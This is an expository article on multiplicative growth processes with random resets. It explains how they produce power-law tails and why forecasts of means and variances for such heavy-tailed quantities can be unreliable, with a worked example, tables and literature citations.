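# Power-law tails and unreliable forecasts of averages and variances: multiplicative growth with random resets

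## Averages, variances and power-law tails

In a multiplicative process with resets, a quantity grows by a percentage of its current size at each step and occasionally falls back to a low starting value. Researchers use such processes as rough models of prices, fortunes, firms and populations, which compound for a while and sometimes collapse. The combination of growth and resets gives the quantity a power-law distribution, in which very large values are rare but a handful of them can make up much of the average and nearly all of the variance. Most forecasts state an average and a margin of error, but for these quantities past data may determine both numbers poorly or not at all.

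### What a forecast of a mean relies on

The mean, or expected value, of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, indicates how far values typically fall from the mean. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 with a standard deviation of 10. Under this forecast, sales would average about 100 over many comparable years and, if they follow the bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) curve, would fall between about 80 and 120 in 95 years out of 100. In *Forecasting*, a review of the whole field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) call this kind of range a forecast interval and describe it as the most widely adopted way to express uncertainty. A common way to calculate one is to use a normal curve with an estimated mean and variance.

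Nobody observes the true mean. Forecasters estimate it from data, and two theorems justify the step. The law of large numbers states that the average of many independent observations from the same distribution approaches the true mean, provided that mean is finite. The central limit theorem adds a rate: if the variance is finite too, the error of an average of n observations follows roughly a normal curve whose standard deviation is the original one divided by √n. Four times as much data halves the error. (Successive values in a time series usually depend on one another. Both results survive if the dependence dies out fast enough, though each observation is then worth less.)

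The moment of order k is the mean of xᵏ. The law of large numbers applies to the sample mean only if the first moment is finite, and an error bar that shrinks as 1/√n also requires a finite second moment. The sample variance is an average of squared deviations, so the law applies to it only if the second moment is finite, and a 1/√n error bar on it requires a finite fourth moment.

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticize the single-number forecasts that research groups produced early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They write that judging a forecasting method by a million observations of a heavy-tailed variable can be the same mistake as judging it by one observation, which everyone would reject.

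### Power-law tails

Extreme individuals barely change the average height of a large sample. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares the tallest man on record, at 272 cm, with the shortest, at 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. Adding the tallest man to a sample of a thousand men of ordinary height moves the average by about a millimetre. City populations vary far more. Newman compares New York, with 8 million people in the 2000 census, with Duffield, Virginia, with 52, a ratio of at least 150,000.

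A quantity has a power-law tail if, for large x, the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x:

$$P(X \ge x) \approx c\,x^{-\alpha}.$$

The tail exponent is α, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Taleb and colleagues use a slightly wider definition in which c may vary slowly with x, as a logarithm does. This doesn't affect the moments below, except possibly when k = α. All values here are tail exponents, but Newman and several others quote the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1.

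In a power-law tail, doubling x divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, which is about 2.3 when α = 1.2, wherever one starts. For a normal curve, going from two standard deviations above the mean to four divides the chance by about 700, and going from four to eight divides it by about 50 billion. Forecasters can therefore treat large enough values as impossible under a normal curve, but not under a power law.

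When a real distribution follows a power law, it usually does so only in the tail. For city sizes, *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that a lognormal curve (explained below) fits most cities, which are small, while a power law fits the largest ones, where most people live. Researchers have to decide where the tail begins, and *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) notes that they have usually picked this cutoff arbitrarily, which leaves the range of the power law uncertain.

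### Which moments exist

Take the simplest case, the Pareto distribution, in which the power law holds exactly from x = 1 upwards. Its density is αx^(−α−1). The contribution to the moment of order k from all values up to some limit L is

$$\int_1^{L} x^k\,\alpha x^{-\alpha-1}\,dx \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-k}\left(1-L^{\,k-\alpha}\right), \qquad k \neq \alpha.$$

If k < α, the term with L vanishes as L grows, and the moment is α/(α − k). If k > α, that term grows without limit and the moment is infinite. If k = α, the integral equals α ln L, which grows slowly but without limit, so the moment is also infinite.

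When α = 0.8, the mean (k = 1) is infinite. Values up to 100,000 contribute 36 to it and values up to ten billion contribute 396, and the total keeps growing without limit, so a sample average has nothing to converge to. When α = 1.2, the mean is 6, but values above 100,000 contribute a tenth of it and occur on average only once in a million draws. A sample of ten thousand will most likely contain none of them, and its average will then usually be too low.

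| Tail exponent | Mean | Variance | Fourth moment | What averaging can do | Newman's estimates, as tail exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α ≤ 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | the average never settles | intensity of wars 0.80; solar flares 0.83; US family names 0.94 |
| 1 < α ≤ 2 | finite | infinite | infinite | the average settles, more slowly than √n | net worth of the richest Americans 1.09; word frequency 1.20; phone calls 1.22; US cities 1.30; web hits 1.40 |
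| 2 < α ≤ 4 | finite | finite | infinite | the √n rule holds for the mean but not for the variance | citations 2.04; earthquakes 2.04; moon craters 2.14; bestselling books 2.51 |
| α > 4 | finite | finite | finite | the √n rule holds for both | none of the twelve |

Newman regards some of these power laws as unconfirmed, and the error bars on the estimates leave out the choice of cutoff, so an exponent estimated at 2.04 could easily be below 2. Still, eight of the twelve quantities have an estimated exponent below 2. Their sums do not tend towards the normal curve of the central limit theorem but towards other limits, the stable laws.

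Any real data set has a finite average, even when the mean of the underlying distribution is infinite. Newman explains the infinite mean by imagining the measurement repeated many times. Most repetitions give a modest average, but occasionally one gives an enormous average, so the average of one data set is a poor guide to the next. Real quantities also have ceilings, since no war can kill more people than are alive, so strictly every moment is finite. This is little help in forecasting. With α = 0.8 and a ceiling at L, the mean is close to 4(L^0.2 − 1), so a forecaster has to know the ceiling, and ordinary data contain almost no information about it.

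Taleb and colleagues call variables with α ≤ 1 "simply not forecastable", meaning that their mean cannot be forecast, and recommend treating all variables with α up to 2.5 the same way in practice. The first claim follows directly from the lack of a finite mean. The second is a rule of thumb based on how much data people actually have, since at α = 2.5 the variance is finite and the central limit theorem holds. Petropoulos and colleagues repeat the 2.5 threshold, but Taleb's coauthor Cirillo wrote that subsection, so it is hardly independent support.

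### Why growth alone is not enough

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Gibrat's law, or the law of proportionate effect, makes size a running product: each period multiplies it by a random factor F. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

$$\ln x_t = \ln x_0 + \ln F_1 + \ln F_2 + \dots + \ln F_t,$$

and the central limit theorem now applies to the logarithms. If the ln F are independent, with mean m and finite variance s², then ln x after t steps is approximately normal with mean ln x₀ + mt and variance s²t. A quantity whose logarithm is normal is lognormal.

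The variance s²t keeps growing, so the distribution never becomes stationary, meaning that it never settles into a fixed shape. For example, suppose a quantity is either multiplied or divided by 1.1 at each step, on the toss of a fair coin. After 100 steps, about two thirds of many independent copies lie within a factor of 2.6 of their starting value. After 10,000 steps, about two thirds lie within a factor of about 13,800. The whole distribution also drifts upwards if m is positive and sinks towards zero if m is negative.

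The result is also not a power law at any time, since a lognormal has finite moments of every order. The two are easy to confuse because a power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and Mitzenmacher shows in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* that a lognormal with a large variance looks almost straight over several orders of magnitude. The mean of a lognormal can also be nearly as unrepresentative as that of a power law. In an example from Taleb and colleagues, 85% of the observations from a lognormal fall below the mean, and half fall below 13% of it.

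To get a stationary power law, something has to keep returning the quantity to low values so that growth can start again, and a floor is enough. Mitzenmacher works through a case of an income model by the economist D. G. Champernowne, in which income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3 but can never go below a minimum. In the long run, the chance of an income of at least x is the minimum divided by x, where x is the minimum times a power of 2. This is a power law with α = 1. Sornette's *Multiplicative processes and power laws* explains why a whole family of processes produces power laws. The logarithm of the quantity moves at random with a downward drift, and a barrier or a small added amount pushes it back up when it gets too low. The exponent is the α for which the mean of F^α equals 1, where F is the random growth factor. In Champernowne's model, α = 1 satisfies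 this condition because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

In processes of this family, the logarithm of the quantity must fall on average, or the distribution keeps shifting upwards. Resets remove that restriction. *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events* (Manrubia and Zanette, 1999) describes a quantity that grows freely but returns to a reference value with a fixed probability per step. A stationary power law follows however fast the growth and however rare the resets, as derived in the next section. The resets were meant to represent "catastrophic annihilation or death events" that originate outside the system. Market crashes, bankruptcies and the local extinction of a species that later recolonises the site fit this description loosely. *Fat Tails and Black Swans* (Zanette and Manrubia, 2021) adds a general reason to expect interruptions: nothing can grow exponentially forever,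 so Gibrat's law cannot hold at all times.

A power law in data does not by itself indicate resets. Mitzenmacher describes a monkey that hits letters and the space bar at random, and the frequencies of its "words" also follow a power law.

### A short history

Vilfredo Pareto described the power-law tail of incomes in 1896 and 1897. Auerbach (1913) found that the number of cities with at least p inhabitants is inversely proportional to p, which is a tail exponent of 1. Most people credit this finding to George Kingsley Zipf, whose 1949 book made it famous. Rybski and Ciccone (2023), in *Auerbach, Lotka, and Zipf*, found that only about a fifth of the city-related works citing Zipf's book also cite Auerbach. They trace the now standard plot of city size against rank to Alfred Lotka in 1925. Gibrat's 1931 book instead fitted city sizes with a lognormal distribution. Other work studied what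 must accompany multiplicative growth to produce a power-law tail. Champernowne introduced a floor in the 1950s, and Harry Kesten proved the power-law result for processes with an added random income in 1973. Manrubia and Zanette introduced their reset model in 1999 and published exact results for finite times in 2021.

### The running example

This section uses one case of the reset model throughout. A quantity x starts at 1. At each step, with probability 0.9, it grows by 10%, so the growth factor μ is 1.1. With probability r = 0.1, it resets to 1, whatever its value. Part of a path might be 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33, 1, 1.1, 1, 1, 1.1.

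A plot of x over a few hundred steps looks like a saw with very uneven teeth. Each tooth is a stretch of uninterrupted growth that ends in a reset, which wipes out all the growth in one step. Zanette and Manrubia call these stretches bursts. Most bursts end early and barely rise above 1. But growth compounds, so a burst's height increases much faster than its length. Ten steps of growth take x to 2.6, twenty to 6.7 and fifty to 117.

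In Zanette and Manrubia's financial interpretation, x is an investor's accumulated gain, μ is the return per period and r is the risk. All investors in the model have the same return and risk, and none has a strategy. Some still look brilliant because, by chance, their last reset was long ago.

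## How random resets turn multiplicative growth into a power law

For any growth factor μ and reset probability r, the rule of the reset model of Manrubia and Zanette is

$$x_{t+1}=\mu\,x_t\ \ (\text{chance } 1-r),\qquad x_{t+1}=1\ \ (\text{chance } r).$$

With μ above 1, x can only take the values 1, μ, μ² and so on, determined by the number of steps since the last reset. Montero and Villarroel (2016), in *Sisyphus random walk*, study the same process on a logarithmic scale, where each growth step adds the same amount and the walker occasionally returns to the start.

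### The tail exponent

Long after the start, x equals μ^m if the last m steps were all growth and the step before them was a reset. The steps are independent, so

$$P(x=\mu^m)=r\,(1-r)^m.$$

In the running example x equals 1 with probability 10%, 1.1 with probability 9%, and 2.6 (ten steps of growth) with probability 3.5%. For x to be at least μ^m, the last m steps must all have been growth, and nothing before them matters. This has probability (1 − r)^m. If X stands for μ^m, then m = ln X / ln μ, and

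$$P(x\ge X)=(1-r)^{\ln X/\ln\mu}=X^{-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{|\ln(1-r)|}{\ln\mu}.$$

The running example has α = 0.1054/0.0953, or about 1.11. The mean is therefore finite and the variance infinite.

Long bursts are exponentially rare, but x grows exponentially during a burst, so the distribution of x has a power-law tail. Each further step of growth multiplies x by 1.1 and the chance of getting that far by 0.9. So x doubles every 7.3 steps while the chance halves every 6.6 steps, and the exponent α is the doubling time divided by the halving time, about 1.1. The chance that x is at least 10 is 7.2%. It falls to 0.57% for 100 and 0.046% for 1,000, so each tenfold increase in size divides the chance by about 13.

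The formula is exact at the values 1, μ, μ², .... Between them the true chance stays constant while X^(−α) falls, so the two differ by up to 10% in the running example. Zanette and Manrubia smooth over the gaps by treating m as continuous. This gives a density of (r/ln μ)x^(−1−α), which has the right slope but integrates to 0.95 instead of 1 in the running example. Montero and Villarroel show that the last value before a reset has the same distribution as x at an arbitrary late time. The peaks of the bursts therefore follow the same power law as the whole series, provided the reset probability does not depend on x.

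With growth fixed at 10% per step, the exponent depends on the reset probability as follows:

| Reset probability r | Tail exponent α | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.54 | infinite |
| 0.08 | 0.87 | infinite |
| 1/11 ≈ 0.091 | 1 | infinite (explosion threshold) |
| 0.10 | 1.11 | finite |
| 0.12 | 1.34 | finite |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | finite |

More frequent resets raise α and thin the tail, because fewer bursts live long enough to become large. In the closing discussion of their 2021 paper, Zanette and Manrubia write that more frequent resets make the exponent smaller, and that high risk therefore gives extreme events more impact. This contradicts their own formula. They are right that faster growth makes the tail heavier.

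The slip matters for the financial interpretation, in which r is risk and μ − 1 is the return per period. Raising the risk alone thins the tail of accumulated gains, and the tail gets heavier only if the return also rises enough. Zanette and Manrubia consider the case in which return is proportional to risk, μ = 1 + κr, and find that α is about 1/κ when r is small. In the running example, κ = 1, and doubling both return and risk to 20% each raises α only from 1.11 to 1.22.

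Manrubia and Zanette suggest that a balance of this kind might explain why so many real exponents lie near 1. Biological and social systems tend to improve their growth, which raises μ, and outside constraints then raise r, which prevents an explosion. This could hold a system near the explosion threshold, where α = 1. They offer no model of how r would respond to μ, so this remains a conjecture.

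### How the tail builds up over time

If x starts at 1, its distribution after t steps is

$$P(x_t=\mu^m)=\begin{cases} r\,(1-r)^m & \text{for } m<t,\\ (1-r)^t & \text{for } m=t.\end{cases}$$

Among many independent copies of the process, those that have reset at least once already take each value below μ^t with its final probability. Those that have never reset are all at μ^t, the highest possible value. Adding up these probabilities, the chance that x is at least μ^m is exactly (1 − r)^m for every m up to t, and zero for larger m. The distribution at time t is thus the final power law with a sharp cutoff at μ^t.

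In the running example, the cutoff is 2.6 after 10 steps, 117 after 50 and about 13,800 after 100. The share of copies at the cutoff falls from 35% to 0.5% and then to 0.003%. The cutoff keeps every moment finite after any finite number of steps, including moments that are infinite in the long run.

The starting value affects only the copies that have never reset, which sit at or beyond the moving edge μ^t. If x starts at 1,000 instead of 1, then after 50 steps 0.5% of the copies are at about 117,000, and the rest have the same distribution as if they had started at 1. Montero and Villarroel add that when growth is more likely than a reset, the most likely value is the edge. This is true only while (1 − r)^t exceeds r, which in the running example means the first 21 steps. After that the most likely value is 1.

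### Continuous time

Now let x grow continuously at rate λ, so that dx/dt = λx, and let resets arrive at random at an average rate of q per unit of time. The time since the last reset exceeds a with probability e^(−qa), and x reaches X after a time ln X / λ. Therefore

$$P(x\ge X)=e^{-q\ln X/\lambda}=X^{-q/\lambda},\qquad \alpha=\frac{q}{\lambda}.$$

The tail exponent is the reset rate divided by the growth rate, and the power law holds exactly for every X above 1. The power law again forms at small X first and spreads upward. Zanette and Manrubia plot a case with λ = q = 1 that starts from an exponential distribution. The final law holds up to X = e^t, which is 7.4 at time 2 and 148 at time 5. Beyond that point, the distribution is still the initial one, reduced in height and stretched toward larger X.

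In continuous time, the running example has growth rate λ = ln 1.1 and reset rate q = |ln 0.9|, which keeps α at 1.11. Reading "10% growth and 10% resets" as continuous rates instead gives α = 1 and an infinite mean. The example is so close to this threshold that whether the long-run mean is finite depends on whether the percentages are treated as changes per step or as continuous rates.

Montero and Villarroel (2012), in *Monotonous continuous-time random walks with drift and stochastic reset events*, add sudden random increases to the steady growth. Their examples are a savings account with occasional deposits, from which the owner can only withdraw the whole balance, and a bird colony that mass emigration cuts back to its resident population. They credit the 1999 paper with the first study of random restarts. The physicists Evans and Majumdar studied a diffusing particle with resets in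 2011, apparently without knowing of the 1999 paper.

### Random growth factors and reset values

Real growth rates vary. Let F be a random growth factor, drawn independently at each step. For x to exceed a large X after a step, that step must not be a reset, and the value before it must have exceeded X/F. Once the distribution has become stationary,

$$P(x\ge X)=(1-r)\,\big\langle P(x\ge X/F)\big\rangle,$$

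where the angle brackets denote the mean over F. A power law cX^(−α) satisfies this equation if

$$(1-r)\,\langle F^{\alpha}\rangle=1.$$

If F always equals μ, this reduces to the earlier formula. Manrubia and Zanette derived the condition in 1999 and tested it by simulation. They give density exponents, so the table lists their values minus 1.

| Growth factor F | Reset probability | Predicted tail exponent |
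|---|---|---|
| exponentially distributed, mean 2 | 0.20 | 0.497 |
| uniform between 0.9 and 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.220 |
| 1, 1.2 or 1.4, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.897 |

The simulated distributions matched the predictions over six to nine powers of ten. All three exponents are below 1, so the simulations tested only cases where the mean is infinite. Tails this heavy are the easiest to see, because a simulation of a given size produces many more very large values at α = 0.5 than at α = 3.

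The value after a reset can vary too. Starting a burst from s instead of 1 multiplies the whole burst by s, so the tail becomes s^α X^(−α). *Stochastic Resetting and Applications*, a review by Evans, Majumdar and Schehr (2019), shows that in general the stationary distribution is the average over reset values of the distributions for each fixed value. The tail is therefore ⟨s^α⟩X^(−α), which has the same exponent but a different height. If the running example reset to 1 or 100 with equal probability, huge values would be about 80 times as likely, but α would still be 1.11. This tail formula fails only if the reset values have a tail so heavy that ⟨s^α⟩ is infinite.

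Manrubia and Zanette also checked this, with μ = 1.1 and r = 0.01. They drew reset values uniformly between 0 and 1, from an exponential distribution with mean 100, and as either 1 or 100. All three gave the same slope, a density exponent of 1.1054, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 0.1054. (The caption of their figure misprints the density exponent as 1.2195.) The digits happen to match those of the running example's tail exponent, which describes a far thinner tail.

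If F can be below 1, x can also become very small, and the distribution has a power law at each end. The condition (1 − r)⟨F^k⟩ = 1 has one positive solution, which is α, and one negative solution, which gives the exponent towards zero. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a quantity is multiplied or divided by 1.1, its distribution widens forever without resets. Resets to 1 with probability 0.1 at each step give it a stationary distribution with an exponent of 4.9 at both ends. If r is 0.01, both exponents are 1.5, and if r is 0.001, they are 0.47. Even very rare resets stop the widening, but they leave very heavy tails.

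### When growth or resets depend on size

So far the percentage growth and the reset probability have been the same at every size. In continuous time, let v(x) be the speed of growth, dx/dt, and q(x) the reset rate at size x. The chance that a burst reaches X is

$$S(X)=\exp\!\left(-\int_1^{X}\frac{q(x)}{v(x)}\,dx\right).$$

The stationary density is proportional to S(x)/v(x), since x spends less time at sizes it moves through quickly. With v = λx and a constant q, this gives the power law again.

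Zanette and Manrubia work out the case in which percentage growth slows as x rises: v = λx^(1−β) with β above 0 and a constant reset rate. The result is

$$P(x\ge X)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{q}{\lambda}\,\frac{X^{\beta}-1}{\beta}\right).$$

For β between 0 and 1 this is a stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but faster than any power, so all its moments are finite. With q/λ = 1.105, as in the running example, and β = 0.1, percentage growth at x = 100 is still 63% of its initial value. The chance of exceeding 100 is then 0.16%, about a quarter of what the power law gives. The chance of exceeding a million is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, against 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the power law. It would be hard to tell the two apart from data that stop at 100, even though only the power law has infinite variance.

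At β = 1, x grows by a constant amount per unit of time, and the tail is exponential. *Breakdown of Linear Response Induced by Velocity-Dependent Stochastic Resetting* (2026) treats a physical example, in which a constant force accelerates a particle whose velocity drops to zero at random moments. The velocity distribution is exponential if the reset rate is constant and falls off faster if the rate rises with velocity. Resets produce heavy tails only if the growth between them is proportional to size.

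Resets that become more likely with size also thin the tail. Montero and Villarroel describe a house of cards that collapses more easily the higher it gets. If the chance of adding another level to ℓ existing ones is proportional to 1/(ℓ + 1), the height follows a Poisson distribution, which has a very thin tail. Takayasu and colleagues found a related result when they imitated a limit on system size by forcing the growth factor below 1 whenever the size exceeded a threshold. Above the threshold, their power law turned into a stretched exponential. Sornette explains that getting far past the threshold takes several unusually large factors in a row, and that this most likely happens when they are all about equally large.

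If the reset rate falls with size, the tail becomes heavier, and there may be no stationary distribution. For example, if the reset rate is proportional to x^(−0.1) and percentage growth stays constant, about one burst in 63,000 would never end with the running example's rates. Zanette and Manrubia's general condition for a stationary distribution is that the integral in S(X) grows without limit as X grows, so that every burst eventually ends.

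Since both rates can vary, the model can fit many distributions. Biró and Néda (2017), in *Unidirectional Random Growth with Resetting*, apply it to citations, Facebook popularity, incomes, settlement sizes and the number of particles produced in high-energy collisions. *Entropic Distance for Nonlinear Master Equation* (2017) lists several standard distributions that different choices of the two rates produce. Biró and Néda point out that one can also work backwards from an observed distribution to rates that would generate it. A good fit to the distribution alone is therefore weak evidence for resets. A stronger test is to measure the growth and reset rates separately and see whether they predict the distribution. Biró and Néda say this is possible for networks, for example.

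### Units that differ from one another

Many data sets pool units, such as firms or cities, that have different μ and r. Montero and Villarroel let the slip probability vary between climbers but stay fixed for each climber. Suppose r is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across units, and every unit grows by 10% per step. The chance of m steps without a reset then averages 1/(m + 1). Two percent of units exceed 100, and 0.7% exceed a million. The few units with r close to zero make this tail heavier than any power law, even though the average reset probability is 0.5, five times that of the running example.

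Differences between units can matter even when they are temporary. In *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes*, Beare and Toda (2022) let each unit switch at random between types with different growth rates and reset probabilities. They build a matrix from the switching probabilities, the reset probabilities and the growth factors' moments of order z. The exponent α is the only positive z at which the matrix's largest eigenvalue equals 1.

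Suppose growth per step is either 20% or zero, each half the time, and the reset probability r is 0.1. If growth is drawn independently at every step, the tail exponent α is 1.10. If a unit instead keeps its current growth rate with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, α is 0.87. The average growth factor is 1.1 and the reset probability is the same in both cases, but persistence lowers α below 1, which makes the long-run mean infinite. A forecaster who estimates the spread of growth rates correctly but ignores their persistence will therefore underestimate how heavy the tail is.

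Units may also exchange part of what they have. Manrubia and Zanette simulated a ring of units that leak to their neighbours at each step, with μ = 4/3. Without exchange, the exponent was above 1 at r = 0.3 and below 1 at r = 0.23. Leakage lowered the exponent in the first case and raised it in the second. At the explosion threshold (r = 0.25), the exponent stayed at 1.

Bernard, Del Vecchio Del Vecchio and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Localization and Multifractality in Heterogeneous Population Growth with Resetting*, combine exchange with permanent differences. Their model has N sites, which can stand for cities, firms or local populations. Site i grows at its own rate mᵢ, gives up part of its population at rate φ to a pool that all sites share equally, and resets to a small value at rate r. The whole system grows at a rate γ. Between resets, a large site's share of the total grows at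 rate mᵢ − φ − γ, so the continuous-time formula gives each site its own tail exponent,

$$\alpha_i=\frac{r}{m_i-\varphi-\gamma}.$$

Sites whose own growth is too slow for the denominator to be positive have no tail, and their share stays near 1/N. Faster sites have smaller exponents. A site with αᵢ below 1 holds a sizeable part of the population with a probability of roughly N^(−αᵢ). This probability is small for any one site, but there may be enough such sites that at least one is large at any given moment. Bernard and colleagues call this state partially localized.

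Ignoring constant factors, their formulas give rough numbers for an example with 32,768 sites, r = 0.1, φ = 0.2, and normally distributed growth rates centred on zero with a best rate of about 1. The system grows at a rate of 0.32, and the best site has an exponent of 0.21. To get from an average share to a sizeable one, this site needs about 22 units of time without a reset. Resets come every 10 units on average, so it succeeds about a tenth of the time. Most of the large shares belong to roughly 60 good sites, each of which has a large share about a sixtieth of the time.

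Without resets, the same model lets a fixed handful of sites keep a large share forever. Bernard (2026), in *Fluctuations and multifractality in stochastic models of interface growth and population dynamics*, explains why resets rule this out. Climbing to the top takes a time proportional to ln N, which increases with the size of the system, while the time between resets does not, so no small, fixed group can keep supplying the leader. High concentration can coexist with turnover at the top, so a ranking of today's largest sites is little help in predicting which will lead later. Bernard also shows that identical sites never become concentrated in this way, because their common exponent is never between 0 and 1.

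Rare resets also slow the whole system's growth more than they slow a typical site's. For normally distributed growth rates and small r, the system's growth rate falls by about √(2Σr), where Σ is the gap between the best and the typical growth rate. With Σ = 1 and r = 0.01, it falls by 0.14, while a typical site's falls by only 0.01. Bernard and colleagues derived these results with approximations that treat the total population as steady, and then corrected for its fluctuations. In one simulated case, the growth rate extrapolated to infinitely many sites was 0.183, while the uncorrected formula gave 0.164. The gap between finite systems and the theory shrinks only as 1/ln N. The results also depend on how the best growth rates are distributed. If many sites have growth rates close to a hard upper limit, the partially localized state exists only marginally or not at all.

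### Other routes to the same tail

Resets are one of several additions that turn multiplicative growth into a power law. The conditions for α are closely related:

| What is added to random growth | Condition for α | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| a floor that x cannot cross | ⟨F^α⟩ = 1 | ln F is negative on average |
| a small amount added at each step (Kesten) | ⟨F^α⟩ = 1 | ln F is negative on average |
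| complete resets with probability r | (1 − r)⟨F^α⟩ = 1 | none on the speed of growth |
| random stopping with probability r | (1 − r)⟨F^α⟩ = 1 | many units, each stopping once |

In Kesten's process, as Sornette describes it, each step turns x into Fx + B. The reset model is an extreme case, with F = μ and B = 0 on a growth step, and F = 0 and B = 1 on a reset step. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the average of ln F is also minus infinity, however fast x grows between resets, so complete resets always lead to a stationary distribution.

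This guarantee does not hold for partial losses. Suppose a crash leaves a fraction f of x, with enough added to keep x from falling below 1. The condition becomes (1 − r)μ^α + r f^α = 1. If crashes in the running example left 20% of the value, α would fall from 1.11 to 0.82 and the long-run mean would be infinite. If they left half, the logarithm of x would rise by 0.016 per step on average and the distribution would never settle. It settles only if crashes leave less than 42%. Zanette and Manrubia suggest that random reset values could represent prudent investors who save part of their gains, and that the power law would persist. But their reset values do not depend on x, so the suggestion does not cover investors who protect a fixed share of what they have.

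In the model of Bernard and colleagues, partial resets can bring back permanent leaders. They interpret f as the fraction of a fortune left after inheritance tax. With normally distributed growth rates, dominant dynasties can last forever if f exceeds exp(−√(Σ/r)). For Σ = 1 and r = 0.1, this threshold is 4%, equivalent to a 96% tax rate. The estimate uses the same steady-total approximation.

Random stopping has the same mathematics as resets but describes a population instead of a single series. Firms or fortunes start small, grow, and end at random times, and their final sizes follow a power law. In an earlier version of *Geometrically stopped Markovian random growth processes and Pareto tails*, Beare and Toda (2017) describe the mechanism as random growth combined with a geometric distribution of ages, which is also the distribution of the number of steps since the last reset.

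We can sometimes distinguish these mechanisms from a record of sizes over time, but not from a snapshot. In Champernowne's income model, where income doubles or halves above a floor, a fortune typically takes as long to shrink as it took to build, and a long record looks statistically the same when read backwards. In the reset model, x climbs for many steps and loses everything in one, so its record read backwards shows sudden jumps to high values followed by steady decline.

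## How the mean and variance change with the forecast horizon

Some forecasts in the reset model are useless even if the forecaster knows μ and r exactly. Real forecasters have to estimate both, which adds further errors. In the running example, the probabilities of ordinary values settle within a few dozen steps and the mean within a few hundred, but the variance never settles.

### The moment formula

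Let M_k(t) be the moment of order k after t steps, starting from x = 1. In one step, xᵏ either grows by the factor μᵏ, with probability 1 − r, or returns to 1, with probability r. The moment therefore follows the rule

$$M_k(t+1)=g_k\,M_k(t)+r,\qquad g_k=(1-r)\,\mu^k.$$

Applying the rule t times gives

$$M_k(t)=g_k^{\,t}+r\left(1+g_k+g_k^2+\dots+g_k^{\,t-1}\right).$$

Each term belongs to one group of copies of the process. Copies that have never reset contribute g_k^t, and copies whose last reset was m steps ago contribute r g_k^m. If g_k differs from 1, the sum in brackets is a geometric series, and

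$$M_k(t)=\frac{r}{1-g_k}+\left(1-\frac{r}{1-g_k}\right)g_k^{\,t}.$$

Zanette and Manrubia give this formula for moments of every order and for every starting value. The moment settles at r/(1 − g_k) if g_k is below 1 and grows exponentially if g_k is above 1.

Since 1 − r = μ^(−α), we have g_k = μ^(k−α), so a moment converges if and only if its order k is below the tail exponent α. Moments of order just below α converge very slowly, because the gap between a moment and its limit takes 1/((α − k) ln μ) steps to shrink to 37% of its size. In the running example, this takes about 100 steps for the mean of x, 17 for the mean of √x, and 9.5 for the probabilities themselves (k = 0).

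### The running example at three horizons

For the mean, g₁ = 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. For the second moment, g₂ = 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.089. The formulas become

$$M_1(t)=10-9\times0.99^{t},\qquad M_2(t)=2.124\times1.089^{t}-1.124.$$

| Steps ahead | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 99th percentile | Chance that x exceeds the mean | Largest possible x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.86 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 48% | 2.6 |
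| 100 | 6.71 | 103 | 1.8 | 60 | 12% | 13,800 |
| 500 | 9.94 | 2.6 billion | 1.8 | 60 | 7% | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| long run | 10 | infinite | 1.8 | 60 | 7% | no limit |

Ten steps ahead, a mean of 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6 describes x fairly well. The standard deviation overtakes the mean at 27 steps. At 100 steps, the range within two standard deviations of the mean is −200 to 213, although x can't fall below 1 and 95% of copies lie between 1 and 14.4. At 500 steps, that range extends more than five billion either side of the mean, but 95% of copies still lie between 1 and 14.4.

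The mean is finite, but its growth depends on large values that hardly any copy reaches. After 43 steps, the distribution up to the 99th percentile no longer changes. Yet between steps 44 and 500 the mean rises from 4.2 to 9.9, entirely because of values above 60. In the long run, the top 1% of values account for 64% of the mean.

If r is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the tail exponent is 2.34 and both moments converge. The mean approaches 1.67 and the standard deviation approaches 1.86. The second moment is close to its limit after about a hundred steps.

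### Where the variance comes from

The second moment grows without bound because of long stretches without a reset. Each further step without a reset multiplies the probability of such a stretch by 0.9 and the square of x by 1.21, so the contribution to the second moment rises by 8.9%. The contribution to the mean falls by 1% with each step, so longer stretches gradually matter less to the mean.

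At 100 steps, about one copy in 38,000 has never reset, and these copies contribute 5% of the mean and 47% of the second moment. At 500 steps, copies that have never reset still contribute 47% of the second moment, but their probability is now 1.3 × 10⁻²³. At a billion draws per second, one would appear about every 2.4 million years on average. Nearly all the rest of the second moment comes from copies that reset only in the first 27 steps. Together, the two groups contribute 95% of the second moment and have a combined probability of about 2 × 10⁻²².

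The standard deviation of 2.6 billion is correct for the process at that horizon, but it describes almost nothing that anyone could observe. It also depends heavily on details that barely affect the mean. In the earlier example, growth is either 20% or zero, drawn independently at each step, and the mean at every horizon is the same as with steady 10% growth. But the average square of the growth factor is 1.22 instead of 1.21, which makes the standard deviation 7.6 times as large after 500 steps.

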